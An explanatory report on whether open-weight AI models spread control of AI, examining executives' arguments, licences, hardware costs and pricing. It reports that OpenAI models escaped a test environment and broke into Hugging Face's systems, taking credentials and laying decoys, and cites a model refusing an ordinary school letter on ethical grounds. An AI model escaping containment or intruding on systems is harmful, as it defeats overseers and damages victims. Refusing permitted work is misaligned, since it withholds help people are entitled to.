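# Open-weight AI models as an argument against concentrated control: what executives claim and how the claim holds up

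## What does it mean to release a model's weights?

A company that builds a large AI model can offer it to the public by running it on its own computers and letting people send it questions, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or by publishing the model as a set of files that anyone can copy. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and runs Meta, argues that spreading very capable AI widely keeps any one company or government from controlling it, and that publishing models helps to spread it. He set out the case at length in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, and other technology executives make similar arguments. Whether they are right depends first on what outsiders receive when a company publishes a model.

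### What is in the download

A language model is a neural network, a very large number of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) describes a first stage that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a second stage that shapes how the model answers, partly through human ratings. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces the finished weights, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model without paying to develop it again.

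Suppose an insurance company wants a model to read claim files and draft replies to customers. It could subscribe to a closed model, which outsiders can use only through a service that the maker runs or authorises. The provider's computers would then receive every claim file and produce every draft. The insurer instead downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says about use. The weights cannot run by themselves, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reserves the term "open-weight" for models that also come with the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the units the model works on), a full description of the network's layout, and enough code to run the model on any input.

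Running the trained model to get answers is called inference, and it takes compute (chips, data centres and power). Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) worked out the hardware needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, in *Beyond Release*. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 810 gigabytes of memory, and the longest input it accepts needs about 123 more. One Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the insurer would need twelve, or roughly $300,000 of chips at early-2025 prices, plus the servers to put them in. Storing each weight in a single byte brings that down to eight chips and $200,000, but sometimes reduces quality.

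Those figures are out of date. CNA, in *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, reported in October 2026 that a newer Meta model with 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, can run on two Apple desktop computers. That may be enough for one developer, but the insurer would need much more hardware to serve two thousand employees at once. CNA adds that operating such models at scale can take significant computing resources and expertise. If the insurer doesn't want to own chips, it can rent them from a cloud company or pay a hosting firm that runs the model for many customers. With a hosting firm, its claim files again go to someone else's computers, though it can change hosts and keep the same model.

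The downloaded model has no information about the insurer's own policies. The insurer can fine-tune it, which means training it further on, say, ten thousand old claims and the staff's replies. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B needs 3.25 terabytes of memory, according to Solaiman and colleagues. Other methods need less because they train only a small set of values. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a newsletter article of June 2026, says such a job takes hours on one high-end chip, presumably for a much smaller model.

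The insurer might also want a model that runs on the laptops of the assessors who visit flooded houses. It can make one by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The large model answers many sample claims, and a small model learns to imitate the answers. Hugging Face (2026), a company whose website many developers use to publish and download models, reports that Meta produced Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, by distilling a larger one.

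The download does not include a finished product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The insurer has to build the equivalent around its weights or get it from somebody else.

### Degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose components are all public. Four situations cover most of what matters to a customer like the insurer.

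| Degree of release | What the insurer gets | What the maker keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service only | Answers, while its account lasts | Weights, code and data | Anthropic's Claude |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | The weights, with conditions on their use | Training code and data, and a legal say over some uses | Meta's Muse Spark Open |
| Weights under a standard licence | The weights, for almost any use | Training code and data | OpenAI's gpt-oss |
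| Full release | Weights, training code and data | No essential component | Ai2's OLMo |

Some services let customers fine-tune a model, but they do it through the provider and the weights stay on the provider's machines.

In a restrictive licence, the maker sets its own conditions, such as an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses, or limits on who can make money from the model. The licence for Muse Spark Open requires businesses with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement with Meta before they sell others access to the model, according to the *Financial Express* article *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Our insurer could ignore that clause as long as it kept the model for its own staff, but a cloud company selling access could not. Users may not follow a licence's conditions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to allegations that the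 Chinese military used Meta's models, which the licence terms expressly prohibited.

Standard licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT come from open-source software, a tradition that Down To Earth's *What is open‑source AI?* traces to the free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s. Lawyers and engineers already know the terms, and the maker of a model cannot add a clause about competitors. By June 2026, AI Central listed Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and gpt-oss among the models under Apache 2.0. But a developer can release a model under a generous licence without disclosing how it made the model. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss, which anyone may download and use although OpenAI did not release the information behind its training.

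Full release, in which developers supply everything an outsider needs to reproduce the model, is rarer. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) gives OLMo, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, as an example.

### What "open source" requires

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It starts from four freedoms. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. People cannot do much studying or modifying without the materials, so the maker must also provide:

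- the weights and other parameters, under terms the Initiative approves;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, under an approved licence;
- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The same requirements apply to a maker who claims only to offer "open source weights".

The third item is a compromise. Developers must share the data they are free to pass on, say where others can find or buy data available elsewhere, and describe the rest in detail. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends this rule with the example of medical AI, where the law may let developers train on records but not republish them. It argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Others think the Initiative conceded too much. *Reimagining Open Source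 and Openness in AI* calls the data rule contested and reserves the label "fully open source" for models with complete training data. Meta objected from the other direction. Its spokesperson, quoted in GZERO Media's *What is open-source AI anyway?*, said that "there is no single open-source AI definition" and that older definitions do not fit today's models.

Volunteers tested the definition on existing models before the Initiative adopted it. OLMo passed, as did Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Four well-known downloadable models (Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral) failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The Initiative says these results are not certifications.

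Executives often call open-weight models "open source." In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote, "We will resume releasing some open source models soon," and Meta published Muse Glimmer the same day. Griffin and Wagner, who covered the essay for Bloomberg and counted at least 16 references to open source in it, noted that users can download and alter Glimmer but do not get everything that went into it. By that description, Glimmer is an open-weight model with a standard licence. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, seems to have used the term just as loosely in October, when he predicted that open-source AI would dominate the sector, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. But Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with 25 signatories including Meta, defines its subject as open-weight models and calls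 for policies to support them.

The loose phrase is harmful because the two things give outsiders different powers. With the weights alone, the insurer can run and change its model, but it cannot repeat the training or check what went into it.

### Five kinds of control

In the executives' argument, "control" covers several different powers. A company that offers its model only as a service has at least five of them. It controls who may use the model, how it behaves, whether it stays available, who can build the next one, and the channels people use to reach it. Which of these five powers does the company lose when it releases the weights?

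A provider that hosts a model controls its use. It can refuse the insurer an account, suspend the account, raise the price or withdraw from the insurer's country. Once the insurer has the model's files on its own machines, the maker can no longer cut it off and has to rely on the licence to restrict use.

A provider decides what its model will refuse, adds filters and can change either overnight. Because the insurer has the weights, it can retrain a model that refuses to handle descriptions of injuries. But the insurer still starts from behaviour that the maker trained in, and without the training data it may have trouble tracing the source of a particular bias.

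Availability matters when a provider retires a model. AI Central gives the example of two Claude models that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026. According to AI Central, customers who had built on them had to switch to another model or see their software break. Solaiman and colleagues list the certainty of keeping the same version as a benefit of running a model locally. Our insurer can use its copy for ten years, but it has no claim on the successor, which the maker may keep closed.

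The fourth kind of control is over building that successor. A new leading model takes data, specialised staff and compute on the scale already described. Released weights provide none of these, but they do give a company a starting point, since it can use fine-tuning or distillation to make a different model from an existing one. How far a company can get this way, compared with a rival that trains from scratch, is an empirical question.

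Channels matter because most people will never download a model. The insurer's customers will use whatever assistant is in their phone, search engine or messaging app. Solaiman and colleagues note that an interface lets people with no technical training use a model, but can also hide content filters and other layers between the user and the model. Much of what Zuckerberg promises in his essay would reach people this way: free versions for billions of users, and a personal agent on any device, including Meta's glasses. He says the agent will have a private mode that even Meta cannot see into, but the agent would still be a service. Other companies can also own the channel. TechCentral.ie reports that developers can get Muse Spark Open through Google's and Amazon's cloud platforms as well as Hugging Face, so some of the control Meta gives up may pass to other very large companies before any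 reaches an insurer.

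## What do executives say open models do to power?

Technology executives have argued since 2015 that people are safer when many of them have advanced AI than when one company does. Their proposals for what to share have changed. OpenAI's founders talked about sharing research and software, while Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 about models that anyone could download. In 2026 he writes mostly about giving each person access to a very capable agent.

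### OpenAI's founders

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that if so, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails that came out largely through Musk's later lawsuit.

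That December the two men became co-chairs of OpenAI, a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges. In the founding statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), OpenAI's researchers described AI as "an extension of individual human wills" and wanted it as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely." The copy now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) omits "safely" and ends the phrase at "as possible."

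Altman and Musk explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy in an interview quoted at length in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015), an essay against the plan. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said it would be open source so everyone could use it, not "just Google." Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil." Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in much the same way. He said nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk said the founders had debated the question "quite a bit" and thought many AIs were probably better than a few.

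Musk gave a somewhat different reason in September 2016, when Altman (2016) interviewed him for *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*. He wanted a world in which "no one company or small set of individuals has control" over advanced AI. He said a well-meaning owner would not be enough, because a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency could steal the system. He called wide distribution the best available option, but thought people would also need a much faster connection between their brains and their computers, so that they could in effect merge with AI.

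In an essay published six days after OpenAI's launch, Alexander granted that sharing makes sense if AI improves slowly and people can control it. But he argued that if AI went from subhuman to superhuman within weeks, open publication would let the most careless developer set the pace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, soon had a similar worry. He wrote to Musk in January 2016 that as they got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open." Musk answered "Yup," according to OpenAI. Sutskever added, in a passage VentureBeat quotes, that sharing everything was still the right short-term strategy "for recruitment purposes."

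OpenAI's founders had promised to distribute AI itself. An early mission page instead promised to distribute the benefits of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broadly human abilities. This is a different promise, because people can benefit from a system they don't control. In his 2024 lawsuit, Musk called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). When OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss in August 2025, it said that broad access to capable American open-weight models "helps expand democratic AI rails" (quoted in Awesome Capital, 2025).

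### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

Zuckerberg took up the argument in July 2024, when Meta released its Llama 3.1 models. In his letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he wrote that open source would bring AI's benefits to more people and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Much of the letter is about developers' everyday needs. He said they want to fine-tune and distil their own models, keep sensitive data away from outside providers, pay less for inference, and avoid depending on a closed supplier. The insurer in the earlier example has the same interests.

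On safety, Zuckerberg argued that if everyone has models of about the same generation, governments and large institutions can check bad actors because they have more compute. Altman, in 2015, had instead relied on good people outnumbering bad ones. Zuckerberg's argument requires some actors to stay much stronger than others, and his 2026 version still does.

### The Wall Street Journal article and the August essay

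Zuckerberg was more guarded in 2025, when he said Meta needed to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). He returned to the theme in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026. He assumed that superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity, would soon exist, and asked "who will have access to it." *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes that question and a qualification from the same article. Zuckerberg thought broad access could handle cybersecurity and some other risks, but he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment to address biological risks.

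Zuckerberg was criticizing AI developers who describe their own technology as extremely dangerous. He wrote that it "seems dangerous" to believe that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed*. He told the New York Times that developing AI in a controlled way would be like "abandoning our values." Mint read this as an attack on OpenAI and Anthropic, though he named neither. Fortune (2026) described the article, the interviews and the August essay as a coordinated media blitz.

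Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone* gives the fullest version of this argument. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in its roughly 6,500 words. Zuckerberg is thinking of democratic government, where people and institutions with competing interests check each other. He discusses other people's fears about AI, including lost jobs, cyberattacks, biological weapons, state surveillance and the loss of human control, and treats each as a question of who holds how much power.

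### Three thought experiments

In the essay Meta published, Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine a superintelligent lawyer, a superintelligent cybersecurity system and a business with superintelligence. For each, he compares a world where one person or company has it with a world where everyone does.

If a landlord takes a tenant to court and only the landlord has a superintelligent lawyer, he can win a case he deserves to lose. If the tenant has one too, the judge is more likely to decide on the merits. Zuckerberg thinks this would be fairer than today's courts, where one side often has more money and skill. But it works only if the two lawyers are about equally good. He promises free versions for billions of people, but also an auction where people can pay for more compute, so a landlord who buys a thousand times as much may still have the better lawyer.

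Cybersecurity is different because attackers and defenders do different jobs. A single person with a superintelligent hacking system could break into almost anything. If everyone has such a system, Zuckerberg expects computer owners to find and fix their weaknesses, making the world more secure than it is now. Defenders have to fix every weakness, though, because an attacker needs only one. Zuckerberg's answer is a "balance" that deliberately favors defenders. He expects them to have more compute and, in some cases, more advanced models, and he wants AI companies to give the US government unfinished versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems early.

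He supports the point with a recent case. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack records, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models that it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The case is good evidence that the victim of an attack may need a model whose refusals it can change or avoid, but much weaker evidence that attacks become rarer when everyone has such models.

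In the business example, a company that alone had superintelligence would outcompete all the others. If everyone has it, people can create things that are impossible today, and the economy becomes more dynamic. The benefit in this example comes mostly from new companies entering the market. Fox Business reported that Zuckerberg, in the July article, predicted people would find it much easier to start businesses without raising large amounts of capital. That would follow if intelligence is what new companies mainly lack. But if a baker and a supermarket chain had the same superintelligent adviser, the chain would still have the advantage of owning four hundred shops.

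In 2026, a few companies own the leading models and sell answers from them to the public, a situation none of the examples describes. The landlord and the tenant can both subscribe to the same excellent AI lawyer, and the provider can cancel either subscription. The thought experiments support wide access, but they do not show that people need the weights, because a cheap closed service would also give everyone access.

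Zuckerberg's own plan relies mostly on such services. Only one of the policy points at the end of the essay is about open source, which he calls "a positive and important force" against centralisation. He comes closer to arguing directly for release when he says that, from the standpoint of human control of AI, the worst danger is that leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them "for themselves." But he leaves unclear whether a laboratory that sells subscriptions to its best model is keeping it for itself, and the warning supports publishing weights only if it is.

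### Why Zuckerberg rejects a single superintelligence

Zuckerberg thinks it is impossible in principle to build one AI system that looks after everybody's interests, which is how some people hope to make AI safe. He argues that people want different things and some of their interests conflict, so a single superintelligence would have to put some values above others. As a small present-day example, he mentions a leading model that refused to help with a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. He wants agents that follow the goals of the person they serve, within "important legal and safety boundaries."

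The argument shows that no system can give everyone all they want. But the same is true of every government, and people still have good reasons to prefer some governments to others. Someone who favours a central system could reply that it might only prevent catastrophes and leave individuals to decide how to live. Zuckerberg answers this better with his remark that, historically, relying on an absolute power to provide for people has not led to safe or positive outcomes. That objection would apply even if everyone shared the same values, because a system with the right instructions could still fail or change hands. Musk made nearly the same point in 2016.

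Zuckerberg also admits a serious difficulty, which is that an AI that improves its own design might get at least a hundred times as much intelligence from the same electricity. With a fraction of the world's compute, it could then outmatch everyone else combined and become the single superintelligence he fears. He proposes that Meta, other leading laboratories and cloud companies build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while using most of it for people's own goals. Under that plan, a few large companies would decide how to divide the compute, and released weights would have no role.

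He also supports distributing power between countries only up to a point. He opposes restrictions on foreign open models because he thinks the restrictions would centralise AI, but he wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips to slow foreign laboratories. His position is that people in other countries should be able to use the models, while their companies should have a harder time building competing ones.

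### The industry letter

Nvidia and 24 other organisations signed the most widely supported statement of the case, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July 2026, before Zuckerberg's article appeared. Microsoft had guided its preparation, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The article was prompted by a debate among US officials about whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the very capable Kimi K3 on 16 July.

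After an appeal to the history of open-source software, the signatories make three arguments about power:

- Open weights increase competition. Organisations can build on an advanced model without training one from scratch, which creates rivalry among model developers and also among makers of chips, cloud services and applications. The signatories expect this to keep the gains from AI out of "a few hands."
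- Customers avoid lock-in. They can keep control of their data, adapt the model and run it where they like, and they do not lose what they have built when they change provider.
- Society avoids "single points of failure." Outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails, and attackers can breach or misuse it. If a whole economy depends on a handful of such models, one failure can reach a great many users.

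The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks." Developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many researchers examining an open model will find its weaknesses sooner. They want protections tied to demonstrated harms. They also ask the government to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, which suggests they do not think weights alone are enough to create new competitors.

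Their idea of power is narrower than Zuckerberg's. They write about suppliers and customers and never mention superintelligence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X. He wrote that open models "enable sovereignty" and that the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post to warn the AI industry*. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, had promoted the letter hours earlier, according to The State of AI.

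The first 25 signatories included Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and two non-profits with roots in open-source software, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Mistral, the French AI developer led by Arthur Mensch, and Hugging Face, led by Clément Delangue, also signed. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both mostly offer closed models. The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026). Willison counted 235 companies by 2 August, and Microsoft closed the list at more than 270. Amazon and Musk's SpaceX also eventually joined Nvidia in signing.

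Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company does not want a ban on open-weight models, but he objects that developers cannot revoke weights they have released.

### What the speakers' companies sell

Axios observed that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. A chipmaker benefits from every model that people run, whoever made it. A company that sells access to its own closed model may lose customers to a free one. Meta earns its money from advertising, and PPC Land pointed out that Zuckerberg never mentions it in the August essay.

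| Speaker | Claim about power | What the speaker's company sells |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2015 | Many AIs can contain a bad actor; nothing could counteract a single dominant one | Nothing in 2015; now mostly access to closed models |
| Elon Musk, OpenAI, 2016 | No company or small group should control advanced AI, because someone could steal or misuse it | Nothing at OpenAI; cars at Tesla and rockets at SpaceX |
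| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, 2024 and 2026 | People and institutions that all have AI check one another | Advertising |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, 2026 | Open models enable sovereignty | Chips |
| Satya Nadella's Microsoft, with the other signatories, 2026 | Open weights increase competition and prevent lock-in and single points of failure | Software and cloud services (Microsoft) |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI, 2026 | More models and wider access are good | Mostly access to closed models |

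A commercial interest is a reason to check a claim carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false. Commercial interest also doesn't explain OpenAI's signature well, since cheap open models could reduce what the company earns from its closed ones.

### The argument as numbered premises

No executive sets out the whole argument in order. Put together from their statements, it runs as follows:

1. **Users can leave.** Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its maker or move it to another host.
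2. **Rivals can build.** Other developers can use the weights to make competing models and products.
3. **No one can withdraw the model.** Existing copies keep working if the maker changes its mind or goes out of business.
4. **Holders check one another.** When many people and institutions have capable AI, none of them can dominate the rest.
5. **So no one controls AI.**

In writing about lock-in and competition, the signatories of the industry letter rely mostly on the claims that open models let users leave a provider and let rivals build with them. Zuckerberg made both claims in 2024. Huang's remark about sovereignty extends the first claim to countries, which can run an open model without depending on a foreign provider.

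The signatories' list of risks is the only place where they state outright that nobody can withdraw a released model. Their promise to customers also depends on this permanence, which protects a criminal who has downloaded the model just as well as it protects an insurer. Amodei's objection starts from the same fact.

Altman in 2015 and Zuckerberg in 2026 argued mainly that those who had AI would keep one another in check. The signatories' argument depends on a more limited claim, that defenders will have models good enough to keep up with attackers. Musk argued mainly that control by a few was so dangerous that wide distribution was the best available alternative, though he was not confident it would be enough.

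For released weights to produce the balance of power Zuckerberg describes, the people who hold AI must check one another, and having the weights must free users from the maker. A reader can accept one premise and reject the other. Someone who accepts the first might still prefer a closed service with free accounts for everybody, since that would also put AI in many hands. Someone who accepts only the second might expect the people who download the weights to do more harm than good.

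The conclusion is also much broader than the first three premises, which, if true, show only that the maker of one published model has lost control of that model. The conclusion that no one controls AI also assumes that published models can compete with the best closed ones, and that no small group holds the other things people need to build and use AI. Zuckerberg shows some awareness of the first assumption when he says that American open models should be the best in the world. The other things people need include the channels through which they reach AI, such as Meta's glasses.

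## What can people do with released weights that the maker cannot stop?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which Zuckerberg cites in his August essay, is the best-documented example of what released weights allow.

### How Hugging Face used an open model

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that an autonomous system of AI agents got into some of the company's internal systems over a weekend and took credentials. Hugging Face noticed because it uses language models to sort its security alerts. It then had to work out, from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, which credentials the agents had touched and which actions were decoys.

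Hugging Face first sent this material to leading closed models through commercial services, whose providers it has not named. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours, where such work usually takes days, and that none of the attacker's data or the credentials in the log left its systems.

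Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that two of its own models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, according to Sherman (2026), *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. An American company had therefore used a Chinese model to investigate an attack by American ones. Z.ai had published the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, under the MIT licence only a month before, according to Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*. Z.ai did not have to approve Hugging Face's use of the model, keep a server running for it or even know about it.

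Zuckerberg slightly overstates what open models did for Hugging Face. In the essay on Meta's website, he says that companies like Hugging Face relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities." Hugging Face describes using GLM-5.2 to understand the attack, but lists its repairs separately and does not credit them to the model. The company also says the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

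Providers of closed models can address the same problem by giving known defenders wider permissions. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence. That may work well next time, but a company has to join such a programme before it is attacked, and the provider decides who can join. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines.

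### What the holder gains

Hugging Face needed privacy and a model that would not refuse. The insurer from the earlier example would value the privacy too, and Meta's prices give some idea of what it is worth. Mixpeek's *Muse Spark* explains that Meta charges less for a "contributor" version of its closed Muse Spark model because it uses those customers' traffic to improve its products. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, lists the contributor version of Muse Spark 1.2 at $0.10 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $0.20 per million of output. Meta's ordinary prices for Muse Spark start at $1.25 and $4.25, so a customer who wants to keep its traffic out of Meta's product development pays at least twelve times as much. The insurer can avoid that choice by running an open model on its own computers.

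A holder can also change how the model behaves. Nvidia supplies software for fine-tuning Muse Glimmer, Meta's small open model. The software also supports reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and is rewarded for better attempts. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) recommends similar tools for the large model that Meta released on 15 October. According to Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open*, Meta gave that model extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without guardrails around it. But a holder can train the model further to weaken that protection.

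People who keep a model's weights can still run an old version after the maker releases new ones, which can matter years later. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 and had reached version 1.3 by 2 September, with two other versions in between. If a policyholder complains in 2031 about a letter that a model drafted in 2026, an insurer that kept the weights can run the same model again to investigate what went wrong. Mixpeek notes that the download of Muse Spark Open is "gated" on Hugging Face, which means that people must accept conditions before they get the files. Meta could stop new downloads, but copies people have already downloaded would still run.

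For customers who don't want to own hardware, the main gain is a choice of hosts. Muse Spark Open was available on its first day from six hosting companies, including Groq and Together AI, and through OpenRouter, while only one provider serves the closed contributor version. If a host raises its price or goes bankrupt, a customer can send the same requests to another host and get the same model. That choice is less secure with Muse Spark Open than with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, because Meta's licence requires larger hosts to reach an agreement with Meta first, a power Z.ai did not keep.

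### Does Muse Spark Open fit on two desktop computers?

Meta says its new model can run on two Apple Mac Studios, desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. The model has 816 billion weights, and whether it fits depends on how many bits are used to store each one.

| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Compared with 1,024 GB in two machines |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,632 GB | 608 GB too large |
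| 8 | 816 GB | 208 GB to spare |
| 4 | 408 GB | 616 GB to spare |

The model does not fit in the computers' memory at 16 bits per weight. Meta doesn't give the number of bits in its announcement, but its claim can only be true of a version compressed to 8 bits per weight or not many more. The computers need the spare memory for their own software and for the text the model is working on. Muse Spark Open accepts inputs of up to a million tokens, and long ones take up a lot of memory.

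At 4 bits, Muse Spark Open would fit on one 512-gigabyte machine much more tightly than the table suggests. Compressed files contain extra numbers for scaling the weights back up, and developers often leave the most sensitive parts uncompressed. Muse Glimmer's 30 billion weights should take 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, but the actual file is 18 gigabytes, according to LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026). If Muse Spark Open grew in the same proportion, it would need about 490 gigabytes, leaving only about 22 gigabytes free for running it.

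Speed depends on how fast the computer can read the weights. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights per token, or 42 gigabytes at 8 bits. Apple's *Mac Studio* page lists a reading speed of 1.2 terabytes per second. That allows at most 29 tokens a second if linked machines take turns, and more if they read in parallel. According to the Czech article Letem světem Applem's *Meta představila Muse Spark Open* (2026), Apple got above 36 tokens a second in its own tests with four linked machines. That would be quick for one person but too slow for two thousand employees to share.

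A 512-gigabyte Mac Studio now starts at $22,299, so two cost $44,598. A machine with the same memory cost $9,499 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026), which attributes most of the increase to a worldwide memory shortage. Two 256-gigabyte machines cost less than one with 512, as Pandey notes in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price* (2026). Four 256-gigabyte machines can also run the model, for roughly $38,000, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026).

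Companies with a server room may soon also be able to use Intel's forthcoming data-centre cards. Intel says four of them can host a model of this size (IT-Online, *Intel throws support behind Meta's Muse Spark Open*, 2026). Four cards with the standard 160 gigabytes each would have 640 gigabytes, which is enough at 4 bits but not at 8. Some open models are much larger than Meta's. The official 4-bit version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes (Pinggy, 2026), so holding it would take four of the 512-gigabyte Macs, or about $89,000.

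### Who will buy and who will rent

Suppose someone buys four Mac Studios for $38,000 and runs them nonstop for a year, generating 36 tokens a second, or about 1.1 billion tokens in total. At $4.25 per million, Meta's closed service would charge about $4,800 for that output, so the computers would take almost eight years to pay for themselves. Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, cost $50 per million output tokens in July, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. At that price, the computers would pay for themselves in eight months.

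This rough estimate leaves out electricity, staff and what services charge for input. Few buyers would keep the machines busy all night, though software that handles several requests at once could increase their output by day. The second comparison also assumes the buyer would be as happy with Muse Spark Open as with Fable. Still, the estimate shows that saving money is a poor reason to buy this hardware unless the alternative is one of the most expensive closed models; privacy and permanence are better reasons.

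Engadget thinks the cost rules out the typical hobbyist programmer but might make sense for a larger organisation that already spends heavily on tokens. A hospital, a bank or an insurer could easily pay $38,000, but may find it harder to hire people to look after the machines. Most customers will probably rent, and can bring the model in-house later if they need to.

People with less money can run less capable models privately. Notebookcheck reports that a compressed Muse Glimmer needs a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which fits in an ordinary desktop computer. Someone who runs Glimmer is as independent as someone who runs Muse Spark Open, but has a model with less than 4% as many weights.

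### What open models have done to prices

If customers can leave and anyone can become a host, the price of using a model should fall. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, examined this with data from OpenRouter, which handled just under 1 percent of the market for running language models. Weighted by use, open models were 84 percent cheaper than closed ones. Nagle and Yue attribute this to competition among the many hosts offering the same open model, which pushes the price close to the cost of the compute.

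This supports the claim that released weights create competition among hosts, but they did much less to reduce the closed companies' share of the business. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones, yet they handled 80 percent of the tokens in the study and earned more than 95 percent of the revenue. Differences in quality explain only part of this. According to MIT Sloan, open models performed about 90 percent as well as closed ones at release, and Nagle and Yue found that open models usually caught up within three to six months.

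Nagle and Yue then looked for buyers who had used a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the tests. If all of them had switched, OpenRouter's customers would have saved between $104 million and $146 million in 2025, more than half of what the platform took in. For the whole market, they estimate the missed savings at $24.8 billion, with a range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

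The finding about OpenRouter is more reliable than the estimate for the whole market, which extrapolates from a very small and unusual sample. The study also ranks models by test scores, so it counts money spent on any advantage the tests don't measure as wasted. It doesn't cover chat subscriptions, fine-tuned models or models that people run on their own computers, and holding the weights matters most for the last two. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which signed the industry letter.

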